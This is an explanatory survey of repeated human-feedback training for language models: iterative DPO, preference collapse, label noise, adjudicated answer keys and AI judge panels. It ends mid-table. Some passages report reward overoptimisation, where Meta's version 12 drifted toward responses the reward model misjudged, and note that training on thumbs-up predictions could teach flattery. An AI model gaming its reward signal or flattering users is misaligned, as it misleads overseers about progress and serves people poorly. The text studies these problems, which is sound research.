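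The researchers isolated the value of newer prompts by training the same model twice, once on prompts from conversations with the latest version and once on prompts from older versions. The newer prompts gave 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. Developers can collect prompts from ordinary use without asking anyone for judgements, so they may get some of the benefit of a new round without new labels.

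Version 12 was the exception, raising breadth by only 0.05% and lowering depth by 2.9%. Before the release, the reward model had scored its responses higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time on users' conversations, compared with 50% to 65% for most successful versions. On conversations from internal testing, the figure was only 43.7%. The researchers concluded that training had pushed the policy towards responses on which the reward model was unreliable. Overoptimisation had occurred again, despite eleven earlier versions and many batches of new labels.

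Version 12 also used a lot of emojis, but emojis alone probably don't explain its failure, because version 11 used a lot of them too and was very successful. For later versions, the researchers changed the instructions to annotators and the mix of training data. They also decided to keep the reward model's preference for a new version below 65%, and ideally at about 60%. The next three versions did well, but one failure and three successes are weak evidence for that particular limit, and another developer would need to find its own.

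Reward models had also overestimated progress before the launch. People preferred each new version to the one just before it only 50.2% to 52.5% of the time, while the reward models estimated 53.6% to 57.6%. A developer who relied on those estimates would have thought the model was improving several times as fast as the human comparisons showed.

Meta also tried to learn from users' behavior. It trained models to predict whether someone would continue a conversation within ten minutes or give a response a thumbs-up. People often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when characters tend to thank and flatter them, so a policy trained on the thumbs-up prediction could learn to flatter. The researchers decided not to train the policy directly on these predictions, citing the failure of version 12 as one reason, but still used the predictions to help choose examples for other training.

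The goal throughout was engagement rather than consensus. Annotators compared responses by how engaging they were, and the final test was how much people used the product. Someone may keep talking to a character because it flatters them, without thinking its replies are good or would be right for anyone else. Average use can also rise while many people use the product less. If all users start out chatting equally, and then 60% chat 20% more while 40% chat 15% less, total use rises by 6%. The study shows that a company can use the loop to increase a measure over many versions, but it provides no evidence that people came to agree with one another or accept a shared result.

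### Whether repeated rounds narrow the model

People with minority preferences could lose out as the rounds continue. Suppose 60% of people prefer a brisk reply and 40% prefer a warm one, and the starting policy writes each half the time. The reward model scores the brisk reply 0.41 higher. With a penalty β of 1 for moving away from the starting policy, the policy with the highest reward after the penalty writes brisk replies 60% of the time, which matches the share of people who prefer them.

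Now suppose the developer repeats the loop and nobody's preferences change. If the penalty still applies to movement from the starting model, the result is the same every time. But some developers measure movement from the previous policy instead. Each round then adds the same push again, and after K rounds the policy is proportional to

π_start(y | x) × exp(K r(x, y) / β)

| Rounds | Brisk replies, measuring from the starting model | Brisk replies, measuring from the previous policy |
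|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | 69% |
| 3 | 60% | 77% |
| 5 | 60% | 88% |
| 10 | 60% | 98% |

Kim and colleagues point out this problem in a method that learns from reward scores, and for the same reason advise against using the previous policy as the reference in repeated DPO. They suggest either keeping the starting model as the reference or subtracting the push the policy has already received. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* also keeps the starting model as its reference, and notes that a similar method from the same period used the previous policy. Two developers who collect identical labels over ten rounds could therefore end up with very different models if they use different references.

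A single round can narrow the model just as much. According to Kim and colleagues, β is usually between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1, the best policy after one round writes brisk replies 98% of the time, although real training may stop before then. With no penalty, it would write only brisk replies. Raheja and Pochhi cite researchers who call this preference collapse and find that it most affects groups with few people in the data.

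Narrowing also affects the next round of labels. When the policy writes brisk and warm replies equally often, about 500 of every 1,000 pairs contain one of each. When 98.3% of its replies are brisk, only about 33 do. In nearly all the other pairs, someone who prefers warm replies has to choose between two brisk ones. A developer who then trains only on the newest labels has little information about warmth, so keeping the older labels helps. Bai and colleagues worried that their policies were producing less varied responses, so they also showed crowdworkers several versions of the policy at the same time.

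Earlier conversations can also reinforce a habit. In one of Meta's experiments, the researchers hid all emojis from the reward model so that it couldn't reward them. The policy's average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the policy was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. When the next round's prompts come from chats with the current model, they contain its habits, and the next model can copy them even if labellers don't prefer them.

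Developers can also lose information about disagreement when they choose which labels to use. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair in a set. They trained one reward model only on pairs where all three agreed, and another on one randomly chosen answer for every pair. On new pairs with unanimous answers, the first model was 70.9% accurate and the second 71.0%, compared with 66.8% for a model without this training. On one annotator's answer to each new pair, whether or not the others agreed, the first was 59.0% accurate and the second 60.2%, compared with 59.0% for the model without this training.

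The researchers treat the disagreements mostly as noise and recommend testing reward models on unanimous pairs. This makes progress easier to measure, but some disagreements may reflect lasting differences in taste, and a test with only unanimous pairs can't show whether a model is getting worse for people in the minority.

More rounds of the same comparisons may not reveal these groups. Raheja and Pochhi cite a result that, when annotators differ, choices between two responses aren't enough to identify the different types of preference, and rankings of three or more responses are necessary. Early in Anthropic's project, about 20 crowdworkers had produced roughly 80% of the data. More rounds with the same 20 people would also provide little information about everyone else's preferences.

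Bai, Wolf, Nie and their colleagues judged their models by win rates, average scores or average use, all of which can rise while a minority gets a worse model. Their results therefore don't show whether repeated human feedback preserves disagreement in practice. A developer could test this by asking the same group of people, after each new version, whether they find its replies acceptable. In an invented example, acceptance rises from 80% to 98% among the 60% of people who like brisk replies and falls from 70% to 50% among the rest. Overall acceptance still rises, from 76% to 79%.

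The developer should ask the same people about a policy trained with the same β on the same number of labels, all collected in one round. If people who like warm replies find that policy just as bad, the cause is how the developer combined the preferences, and going back to a single round would not help them.

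## Training repeatedly on one round of human preferences

A developer who can't afford new human labels for every version of a model can still train it repeatedly. The developer collects people's answers once and trains a reward model on them, and the reward model then labels all of the policy's later outputs. This counts as single-round elicitation however many times the training repeats, because people give no further answers.

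### How iterative DPO works

Iterative DPO is a common way to train repeatedly on one round of human preferences. Suppose a developer has 3,000 prompts, each with two replies and one person's choice between them. The developer first fits a reward model to these choices and doesn't change it afterward.

The policy then writes eight replies to each of the first 1,000 prompts. The reward model scores all eight, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring replies become the preferred and rejected replies in a new pair. DPO trains the policy on these 1,000 pairs. The cycle repeats with the updated policy and the next 1,000 prompts, and a third iteration uses the last 1,000.

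By the end, the policy has trained on 3,000 pairs that no human has judged, whereas offline DPO would have trained it on the 3,000 human choices.

The reward model can also learn from more human labels than the policy's own dataset contains. *RLHF Workflow* trained its reward model on a mixture of public preference datasets because new human feedback was too expensive. If the policy then improves, the extra labels are an obvious explanation. An improvement is harder to explain when both methods start from the same labels.

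### Why relabelling shouldn't help

According to the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, no calculation can add information about something that has already been measured. Let P stand for people's preferences, D for the labels they gave, and L for anything a developer works out from D without asking people again. Then

I(P; L) ≤ I(P; D)

where I is the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. The labels that a reward model gives to new replies are part of L, so they can't add anything about people's preferences.

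*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proved a stronger result. If training always finds the best fit, and reward models and policies can represent exactly the same preferences, then training through a reward model gives the same policy as training on the labels directly. Suppose A and B are the only possible replies, the starting policy writes each half the time, and β is 1. With the drivers' three votes for B and two for A, training through a reward model gives a policy that writes B 60% of the time. DPO trains on the same votes without a reward model, and its best-fitting policy also writes B 60% of the time.

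Relabelling could even do harm. The reward model would mark B as the winner of every new pair of A and B, so the new labels would hide that two people preferred A.

In practice, however, relabelling usually helps. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) cites several studies in which iterative DPO gave much stronger results than offline DPO. Swamy and colleagues compared the repeated and offline versions on a summarising task, using the same starting model, human labels, optimiser and settings for both. In the repeated version, the policy wrote 25 summaries per prompt and the reward model picked the best and worst. Judged by OpenAI's GPT-4o, the policies trained on relabelled summaries had win rates 10 to 12 percentage points higher. The gap stayed about the same when the researchers used only a fraction of the human labels.

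### Learning from the policy's own responses

One explanation is that a policy learns more from its own current responses than from old ones. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) made the early case for this at Google DeepMind in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They used an 11-billion-parameter model in place of human labellers, and much smaller policies and reward models. On four public datasets, policies that learned from their own responses generally did better than offline policies that had moved equally far from the starting model.

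The researchers then saved every labelled pair from the online training, shuffled the pairs, and trained a new policy on them. If online training worked better only because it produced better data, the new policy should have performed as well as the online one. On most of the datasets it hardly improved on ordinary offline training, although on one it came close to the online result. The timing of the pairs therefore seems to matter, because feedback against writing full pages of warnings is most useful while the policy is still writing them.

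Pairs of responses written by a finished, much better policy didn't help much either, but pairs from a model close to the starting policy did help. This is probably because a policy learns little from a comparison between two responses it would almost never write.

Swamy and colleagues object that this can't be the whole explanation. Once a developer has a reward model, they could in theory calculate the best policy without sampling any responses. Sampling may make that calculation practical, but this doesn't explain why the reward model's labels are worth learning from. When the researchers nearly tripled the number of prompts on which the policy wrote responses, its win rate barely changed, which suggests that having more of these responses wasn't what helped.

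### A reward model that is easier to fit

DPO derives a score from the policy's own probabilities, which researchers call an implicit reward model. They call a separate model that produces its own score an explicit reward model.

Zhang, Zhou and Cai argue in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* that explicit models are easier to fit. With a 1.4-billion-parameter language model, the output layer of the explicit version has about 2,000 adjustable numbers and gives the whole response one score. The output layer of the implicit version has about 103 million, and the model adds up a separate score for every token (a word or part of a word). The implicit version therefore has many more ways to match the labels, including ways that won't work on new responses.

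Their theorem covers a simplified case in which training chooses the best-fitting of N possible preference rules, one of which is correct. With n labels, the error is at most

2 log(N/δ) / n

with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The error here is a squared distance between the predicted and true preference probabilities. With 4,700 labels and δ at 0.05, the limit is 0.0042 for a thousand rules and 0.0072 for a million. This is only an upper limit, and real networks don't choose from a finite list, so the theorem supports the argument without showing how big the difference is.

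The researchers also trained both kinds of model on labels assigned by coin toss. The implicit model memorised the random labels almost perfectly, while the explicit one did no better than guessing. An explicit model of this size could perhaps memorise them too with different settings, but with the settings used, the implicit model was much more likely to learn noise.

In other tests, separate reward models also judged responses better. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that implicit models rely more on superficial cues in individual tokens and tend to do worse on unfamiliar responses. For example, an implicit model might learn to favour the words "boiling water" and miss the same advice in a reply that mentions a kettle instead. Swamy and colleagues found that separate models predicted preferences more accurately and were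 better at picking the best of several new summaries.

However, Tang and colleagues found that offline policies that predicted preferences more accurately didn't generate better responses. Greater accuracy seems to help when a model labels responses to train a policy, but a network that predicts preferences well can still generate poor responses.

Swamy and colleagues suggest this is because, for many tasks, it is easier to recognise a good answer than to write one. A reward model only has to learn a fairly simple rule for judging summaries, and further training then searches for a policy that scores well under that rule. Offline DPO has to learn how to write good summaries directly from the labels, which is harder. The labels contain the same information in both cases, but training a reward model builds in the useful assumption that the rule is simple.

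If this is right, relabelling shouldn't help when judging is as hard as writing. Two experiments tested this. In the first, the summaries were only two words long, and an iteration of relabelling raised the win rate by at most about one point. The second scored full summaries by how many words they shared, in order, with a summary written by a person. A model could judge by that rule only if it knew the person's summary, and then it could just copy it. Relabelling brought no improvement there, although more offline training did, so the policy still had room to improve. These are good tests of the idea, but the preferences came from GPT-4o in the first and a formula in the second, not from people.

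DPO's training objective may also cause some of the problem. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO can't improve a policy on prompts where it is weak without making it worse on prompts where it is already ideal. Suppose 60% of people prefer brisk replies, and the ideal policy writes them 60% of the time. If the starting policy already does this, DPO with a β of 1 moves it to 69%. Training through a reward model with the same penalty has the same best policy, so this flaw alone doesn't explain why relabelling helps. But Hu and colleagues got higher win rates than DPO by changing the objective, without adding a reward model, so there are other ways to improve offline training.

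### Using the reward model without new responses

If the reward model is what matters, a developer might be able to skip the new responses. Zhang, Zhou and Cai tested this with a one-pass method called DP3O. It fits an explicit reward model to the human labels, then uses the model's predictions to soften those same labels. For each pair, the policy trains towards a target probability for the response that the person preferred:

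target = α + (1 − α)p

Here p is the reward model's estimate of the chance that a person would prefer that response, and α sets how much weight the original label gets. Plain DPO always uses a target of 1. If the reward model gives a 70% chance and α is 0.5, the target is 0.85. If the person had chosen the other response instead, its target would be 0.65. The label still affects the target, but neither choice is treated as certain.

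Softer targets can also preserve disagreement. If the reward model correctly estimates that 60% of people prefer brisk replies, its predictions keep the 60-40 split, whereas iterative DPO marks the brisk reply as the winner every time.

The main experiment used a policy with 2.8 billion parameters and a public set of conversations from Anthropic, with 4,700 prompts for training and 2,500 for testing. Iterative DPO ran for three iterations, each on a third of the prompts, with eight responses per prompt. The table shows how often each policy beat the starting policy and the preferred responses in the dataset.

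| | Against the starting policy | Against the preferred responses | Average | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 78.62% | 47.90% | 63.26% | 0.92 hours |
| Iterative DPO, first iteration | 53.04% | 29.45% | 41.24% | |
| Iterative DPO, second iteration | 78.01% | 45.66% | 61.84% | |
| Iterative DPO, third iteration | 84.30% | 61.09% | 72.69% | 2.67 hours in total |
| One-pass method | 82.65% | 53.24% | 67.95% | 1.55 hours |

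Iterative DPO did much worse than offline DPO after one iteration and did better only in the third, so a developer who stopped early would have wrongly concluded that iterative DPO was no better. With 2,500 test prompts, random variation in the choice of prompts would shift each figure by about one point, although retraining the models could shift the figures by more.

The paper's abstract describes the one-pass method as comparable to iterative DPO, with about 42% less training time. The method does save that time, but it closed only half of the gap between offline and iterative DPO, gaining 4.7 of the 9.4 points. It closed 71% of the gap when measured against the starting policy and 40% when measured against the preferred responses.

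In another of the paper's tests, the policy acted as its own reward model and labelled its new responses. After three iterations it reached 66.76%, 3.5 points above offline DPO. Using a separate reward model instead added 5.9 points, giving the 72.69% in the table. In this comparison, the separate reward model accounts for most of the gain over offline DPO.

The new responses also matter. Iterative training with softened labels reached 74.25%, 6.3 points more than the one-pass method, which also used softened labels from a separate reward model. That difference must come mostly from the new responses, including the stronger contrast between the best and worst of eight responses. Both explanations therefore account for part of the gap.

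The researchers also tried the one-pass method on larger models. With Mistral-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, it scored 17.6% on an automated chat benchmark, compared with 15.1% for DPO and 16.6% for an earlier method that also learns from a separate reward model. The one-pass method performed nearly as well as iterative DPO in about half the time.

In the main experiment, a seven-billion-parameter "golden" reward model, rather than people, supplied the true preferences and determined the winners. According to the main text, it also labelled the training pairs, but according to an appendix, it was used only for evaluation. Its preferences followed the Bradley-Terry model, which the explicit reward model also assumes, so they were easier for that model to predict than real people's preferences would be. In a separate test that used a language model's judgements as the true preferences,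 the explicit reward model still predicted 82.4% of them.

### When the first labels are wrong

Without new human answers, a reward model can't detect mistakes in the old ones. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists inexperience, inattention, unclear context and deliberate sabotage among the reasons labels can be wrong.

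Zhang, Zhou and Cai simulated such mistakes by flipping some of the labels at random. If 80% of people prefer a response, flipping 30% of the labels reduces its share of them to 62%, and flipping 45% reduces it to 53%. For close comparisons, 4,700 labels with 45% flipped contain about as much information as 47 correct ones. The table shows the average win rates.

| | No labels flipped | 30% flipped | 45% flipped |
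|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.26% | 49.13% | 37.62% |
| Iterative DPO, first iteration | 41.24% | 40.85% | 19.34% |
| Iterative DPO, second iteration | 61.84% | 44.15% | 12.80% |
| Iterative DPO, third iteration | 72.69% | 54.40% | 11.33% |
| One-pass method | 67.95% | 59.60% | 39.89% |

With 30% of the labels flipped, repeating the training still helped, and iterative DPO still beat offline DPO. But iterative DPO did worse than the one-pass method and about as well as a version of offline DPO (55.01%) that allows for a fixed rate of wrong labels.

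With 45% of the preferences flipped, every iteration made the policy worse. By the third iteration, it beat the starting policy only 16.76% of the time. Offline DPO and the one-pass method beat the starting policy slightly more than half the time.

A small error can grow in this way. Suppose the flipped labels have trained the reward model to give replies recommending boiling water a 52% chance of beating replies recommending a scraper. Suppose also that the policy writes each kind half the time and that nothing else affects the scores. A set of eight replies then includes at least one of each kind on 99% of prompts. On all of those prompts, the reward model ranks a boiling-water reply best and a scraper reply worst, so a 52% preference produces almost unanimous labels.

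If the policy now recommends boiling water 90% of the time, at least one of the eight replies still recommends a scraper on 57% of the next prompts, and the reward model rejects it again. With softened labels on the original pairs, the reward model would have contributed a target of only 52%, which would barely have changed the policy.

The reward model can also go out of date along the way, as those of Tang and colleagues did during online training.

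Chen and colleagues suggest another way to limit the damage. Their method estimates an error for each label and penalises the size of that error with a weight λ, which in effect limits how hard any one label can push the policy. If the current scores put the rejected response ahead by 2, ordinary training pushes at 88% of full strength to reverse the order. With λ at 0.3, the push is at most 30%. The method makes most sense when only a few labels are wrong, because the penalty favours explanations with few errors.

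It is hard to say how often real labels are wrong, because a label that looks wrong may record an unusual preference. An error rate of 45% is extreme, but real mistakes aren't usually random. Softening the labels won't correct a mistake that most people share, because the reward model's predictions will contain the same mistake.

### A fair comparison with new human answers

These experiments show that offline DPO doesn't learn all it could from one round of human answers. When iterative training beats offline training, the advantage may therefore not come from asking people again.

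Researchers testing whether new human labels help should compare the resulting policy with the best one trained on a single round of labels. Suppose offline DPO wins 63% of comparisons, and using a reward model to label the policy's new responses raises this to 73%. A third policy, trained with the same number of human labels but with half of them collected on newer responses, wins 75%. Collecting labels on newer responses seems to add 12 points over offline DPO, but it adds only 2 over the best single-round policy.

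The experiments don't show that relabelling can replace new human answers, because none of them compared the two. An equal-budget test could compare them if both versions used a separate reward model and the same number of iterations, so that only the timing of the human answers differed.

A developer who relies on relabelling can check the reward model before each iteration by having people carefully compare about 400 pairs of the latest responses. If the reward model predicts 70% of their choices, the margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points either way, which is small enough to distinguish the model from guessing. If its accuracy is close to 50%, the developer should stop and collect new labels. The check is a small second round of human feedback, but it requires far fewer answers than relabelling everything by hand.

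## Evaluating AI systems on combined judgements

When a developer checks a reward model against 400 human choices, those choices are the reference answers, which the evaluation treats as correct. Together they form the answer key. A developer can build the key by majority vote in a single round or by adjudication, in which the judges re-examine a disputed item and discuss it until they settle on an answer. The two methods can produce different keys, so a system's score can depend on which method the developer uses.

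### One system, two scores

Suppose three people judge whether each of 100 replies is factually correct. The majority vote and the adjudicated verdict match on 90 replies and differ on 10. An AI system then judges the same 100 replies. On each of the 10 disputed ones it has to match one key and miss the other. If it matches the vote on m of them, then

score against adjudication = score against the vote + 10 − 2m

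The vote agrees with the adjudicated verdicts on 90 of the 100 replies, so a system that scores 85 against the vote could score anywhere from 75 to 95 against the verdicts. A system that matches the vote on all 100 replies scores 90 against the verdicts.

The choice of key can also change which of two systems looks better.

| | Right on the 90 undisputed replies | Matches the vote on the other 10 | Score against the vote | Score against adjudication |
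|---|---|---|---|---|
| System P | 82 | 8 | 90 | 84 |
| System Q | 84 | 2 | 86 | 92 |

P leads by 4 points with one answer key and trails by 8 with the other. A system trained on majority votes from similar people will tend to resemble P, because it has learned the mistakes that most voters make.

### Adjudicating eye photographs

One of the most detailed comparisons of the two methods comes from medicine. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) studied diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that damages the retina. Doctors grade photographs of the eye on a five-point scale, from no disease to the most severe form. Three retina specialists graded 1,813 usable photographs independently, then discussed every photograph on which they disagreed until all three gave the same grade.

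The majority vote from the specialists' first grades differed from the final consensus on 113 photographs, about 6%. In 97 of those cases, the discussion led to a more severe grade. The specialists agreed after discussion that 210 photographs showed at least moderate disease. The majority vote had missed 25 of these (11.9%), and each specialist alone had missed between 18% and 26%.

The signs of this disease are small. A microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel, may take up only a few pixels. If only one of three specialists notices it, the majority vote will be wrong. In a discussion, that specialist can point it out and the others can look again.

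Three less specialised ophthalmologists also graded the photographs, without discussion. Their majority vote differed from the specialists' consensus in 193 cases, and a retina specialist reviewed each one to find the likely cause. The ophthalmologists had missed a microaneurysm in 69 cases. Another 39 involved telling real damage from artefacts such as dust on the lens, and in these the vote had usually been too severe.

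Collecting more votes didn't bring the majority closer to the consensus. The majority of all six doctors' independent grades differed from the consensus on 124 photographs, compared with 113 for the three specialists alone. This test favours the specialists, though, because they reached the consensus themselves.

The same problem affects the whole study, because "missed" means only that the specialists later agreed on a more severe grade. Nobody checked the consensus against a better scan or the patients' later eyesight, and the specialists never discussed mistakes that all three had made at the start. The consensus was still probably more accurate, since many corrections concerned things that a second doctor could see once somebody had pointed them out.

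A single round with clearer definitions could have prevented some of the disagreements. The specialists found that they had been drawing the boundaries between grades in different places, and more precise definitions resolved many disputes. Some had also used a different distance rule for a related condition. New graders could follow the clearer definitions from the start, although the specialists needed a discussion to discover that the old ones were unclear.

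Krause and colleagues then scored several versions of an AI system against both keys. Each score below is the chance that the system ranks a random photograph with at least moderate disease above a random one without it.

| | Majority vote | Adjudicated consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Original system | 0.952 | 0.942 |
| Original system with sharper images | 0.978 | 0.960 |
| Final system | 0.986 | 0.986 |

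The total improvement was 0.034 when measured against the majority vote and 0.044 against the consensus. The difference was bigger when the task was to detect any disease at all. In that task, sharper images raised the score only slightly against the majority vote, but from 0.952 to 0.984 against the consensus. A developer who had only the majority vote might have decided that sharper images weren't worth the trouble.

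The researchers had used adjudicated grades for 3,737 other photographs to choose the system's settings, which may have helped the system on the second key. Those photographs made up only 0.22% of the development data. A developer can likewise train on cheap labels and save adjudication for the small sets used to choose and test a model.

### Which disagreements discussion can settle

In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) studied when discussion resolves disagreement. They recruited 316 online workers for two tasks. In one, workers decided whether an Amazon review was sarcastic. In the other, they used a written definition to decide whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a certain place.

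Workers first answered alone. The researchers then put them into groups of three with one dissenter, and each group discussed its case in an anonymous text chat. Afterwards everyone gave a final answer privately, choosing one of the two labels or "irresolvable".

On 25 sentences with known answers, workers who had discussed the sentences were more accurate than those who had only seen how others answered or had only answered again. Neither of the other two groups detectably improved on the first answers, but they had only 26 and 24 workers. The researchers also left out every answer that a worker had changed to "irresolvable". If workers gave up on sentences they would otherwise have got wrong, this made discussion look more accurate than it was.

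Groups agreed less often when their members thought the case was subjective, the definition fuzzy or the evidence contradictory. In the researchers' statistical model, a group that would otherwise have an even chance of agreeing has about a 10% chance if every member calls the case subjective, and about a 19% chance if every member calls the definition fuzzy. But members named these causes after the discussion, so some may have called a case subjective because they had failed to agree.

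Groups sometimes agreed on a wrong answer, and this was more likely when more members thought the case needed expertise they lacked. Workers also had a small financial reason to agree, because they could earn a bonus only if the whole group gave the correct answer.

Clearer wording can remove a lot of disagreement without any discussion. In *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (2023), people judged how pairs of sentences related to each other. Their agreement, measured by kappa (0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement), was 0.12 for ambiguous sentences and 0.67 after the researchers rewrote them to have one meaning. If a developer had paid a group to discuss the original sentences, the group would have spent its time arguing about which meaning to choose.

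*Judgment Sieve* (2023) estimates whether the uncertainty about an item comes mainly from ambiguity or from disagreement, and uses discussion only for disagreement. The people in the discussion also write a guideline for similar cases, which new judges can then apply in a single round.

### Agreeing on the criteria in advance

Many recent benchmarks for long AI responses ask experts to agree on criteria instead of verdicts. A rubric lists the criteria and the points for each. For the windscreen question, a rubric might give 5 points for warning that boiling water can crack cold glass, give 3 for recommending a scraper, and deduct 6 for recommending the kettle. A judge, usually an AI model, checks a response against each criterion. The experts have to agree only once per question, and the developer can then score any number of new models.

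AI judges seem to be more accurate when experts write their criteria. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites a finding that replacing AI-written criteria with expert ones made AI judges about 27% more accurate.

*HealthBench Professional* (Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026) uses rubrics to score responses to clinicians. For each of its 525 cases, three or more physicians wrote and repeatedly adjudicated the rubric over three phases. Other benchmarks give experts less contact with one another. In *MedDialogRubrics* (2026), three experts vote independently to keep or delete each criterion, which is kept if at least two vote for it. The organisers then use the experts' comments to merge and reword the remaining criteria, so the experts vote on the earlier wording.

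Reviewers for *Xpertbench* (2026) send a faulty rubric back to its writers until no problems remain. For *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), an AI model flags criteria that look vague or combine two requirements, and an expert decides whether to change them. These rubrics usually stopped changing after two or three passes.

People can agree on a criterion and still disagree about whether a response meets it. In *PRBench* (2025), an independent expert accepted 93.9% of the criteria for questions on finance and law. But in *Rubricon* (2026), researchers who weren't experts in the relevant fields checked responses against 367 criteria from a different benchmark, and they matched the experts' verdicts only 64% of the time. Their lack of expertise probably explains some of the gap. An AI judge matched the experts 72.5% of the time.

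The extra rounds probably remove many badly written criteria. But none of these figures compares models' scores before and after the experts revised a rubric, so a developer can't tell from them whether the revisions change which model scores highest.

### Panels of AI judges

A developer can also replace a single AI judge with a panel. In one-pass voting, several models, or several runs of one model, answer independently and the majority wins. In a multi-round debate, each judge reads the others' responses and answers again, and the panel votes after the last round.

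*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debate with voting on seven benchmarks, including arithmetic, medical questions and common sense. Each panel had five copies of a small open model. The table shows average accuracy, with the debate results taken from the kind of debate that did best after two rounds.

| | One judge | Vote of five | Debate, two rounds | Same debate, five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
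| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.9% | 67.5% |

Debate usually beat a single judge, but voting did better still. Voting also required fewer answers, five compared with 15 for two rounds of debate.

For the Qwen model, arithmetic accounts for the whole gap between voting and debate. Its accuracy on arithmetic questions fell from 99% with voting to 76% after two rounds of debate, while both methods average about 73% on the other six benchmarks. For Llama, voting still leads debate by more than 2 points when arithmetic is excluded.

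### Why debate might not help

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a mathematical model in which each judge keeps a tally for every possible answer. Suppose five judges each start with 6 marks for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one, so each gives the right answer 60% of the time. After a round, every judge adds the five answers given, including its own, to its tally, one mark per answer. On average three of the five are right, which makes 9 marks out of 15, or 60% again. If four happen to be right, each judge's chance of being right next time rises to 67%, and if only two are, it falls to 53%. Over many questions these changes cancel out.

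Mathematicians call a quantity like this a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its current value. Voting, by contrast, can raise expected accuracy. When five independent judges are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68.3% of the time. If they vote after one round of debate, the figure drops slightly, to 67.5%, because an unlucky first round misleads all of them at once.

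The model leaves out judges' explanations, which are the main reason to expect debate to help. If a judge can show the others an error in a calculation, right answers should persuade more judges than wrong ones. The theorem shows only that judges gain nothing on average if they treat every answer as one more vote. It also assumes that each judge hears from others who are, on average, as likely to be right as that judge, though the researchers prove a related result for mixed panels.

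The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem. The models did see one another's responses, and their average accuracy still stayed roughly flat from round to round.

The researchers also tried letting judges keep any correct answer once they had given it. With this rule, five rounds of debate raised accuracy on logic questions from 50% to 68%, but applying it requires already knowing the answers. In a more realistic version, judges kept their answer if it matched the majority. This improved on ordinary debate but, on average, didn't beat a simple vote.

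These results may not carry over to newer models or to judging AI responses. A 32-billion-parameter model gave a similar result, but on only two benchmarks. The task closest to judging was predicting which of two responses a person had preferred. Voting and debate both scored close to 50% on it, which is what guessing would achieve. Because the judges couldn't do this task alone, their scores are weak evidence about how to combine better judges.

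Voting improves accuracy only if the right answer is the one the judges are most likely to give. With two possible answers and judges who are each right 40% of the time, the majority of five is right only 32% of the time, and the majority of 25 about 15%. Five copies of one model may well share a mistake, and a larger panel of copies would then be more likely to reach the wrong answer.

### Cases where debate helped

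In one test by Choi and colleagues, the judges played different roles, such as doctor and psychologist. On medical questions, debate scored 84.2% and voting scored 82.4%. On maths problems with a different set of roles, voting still did much better than debate.

Pokharel, Dantu and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving Unanimous Consensus Through Multi-Agent Deliberation*, required all the models in a group to agree, and recorded the discussion as hung if they didn't. The share of models with the right answer rose over the rounds for a 70-billion-parameter model, but levelled off or fell for a 13-billion-parameter one. This suggests that models must be able to recognise a good argument before debate can help them.

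As in the Delphi experiments, some of the improvement may have come from answering again, because each model also reviewed its own earlier answer in every round. The method's 80% accuracy on a set of school maths problems is also unimpressive, since Choi and colleagues got 94% on problems from the same set with a single vote among five small models. The two studies used different models and prompts, so the comparison is rough.

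*Voting or Consensus?* (2025) found that the best way to end a debate depends on the task. Requiring agreement improved results by 2.8% on knowledge questions, and voting improved them by 13.2% on reasoning problems. These findings can help in choosing how to end a debate, but they don't show that holding one is worthwhile.

### Whether AI judges change their minds

Debate can't correct a judge that never changes its answer. Ersoz (2026), in *12 Angry AI Agents*, tested this with the plot of *12 Angry Men*, a 1957 film in which one juror gradually persuades the other eleven to acquit a defendant. In each of 18 runs, twelve copies of one model, either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's Llama 4 Scout, played the jurors.

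Seventeen trials ended without a unanimous verdict. GPT-4o's jurors changed about one vote per trial, even when instructed to keep an open mind. The same instruction raised Llama's average from two vote changes per trial to six. Ersoz concludes that heavier training on human preferences makes a model more rigid. That is possible, but the two models differ in many other ways, and each combination of model and instructions had only three trials.

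The instructions also encouraged jurors to hold their positions by giving each one biases, favourite arguments and, in most trials, a starting vote. A model that stuck to its position may only have been following its assigned role. Both models are also now old, and an evaluation panel wouldn't normally have such roles or need all twelve members to agree.

In the arithmetic test described earlier, the judges had the opposite problem, and many gave up right answers. The number of changed votes therefore isn't enough to judge a debate. Suppose a panel gets 70 of 100 items right before a debate and 71 after it. It may have corrected one mistake and changed nothing else, or corrected 15 and introduced 14. The debate is much riskier to rely on in the second case, and a developer can tell the two cases apart by recording every answer before and after.

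### Questions without one right answer

Everything so far assumes that a right answer exists. A developer can also ask a panel questions that may not have one, such as whether a reply should be warm or brisk, or how bluntly an assistant should talk about a health risk. If informed people still disagree, scoring against a single reference answer hides that disagreement and counts a response that many people prefer as wrong. Single-choice labels have the same problem when people find several replies acceptable.

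A developer can use the distribution of people's answers instead. *CrowdTruth 2.0* (2018) describes an early version of this, which records everyone's answers to an item as a list of counts so that ambiguity isn't lost. Suppose 60% of people prefer reply A, and three systems predict that share.

| Predicted share for A | Against the majority answer | Squared distance from 60% | Average squared error on one person's answer |
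|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Right | 0.1225 | 0.3625 |
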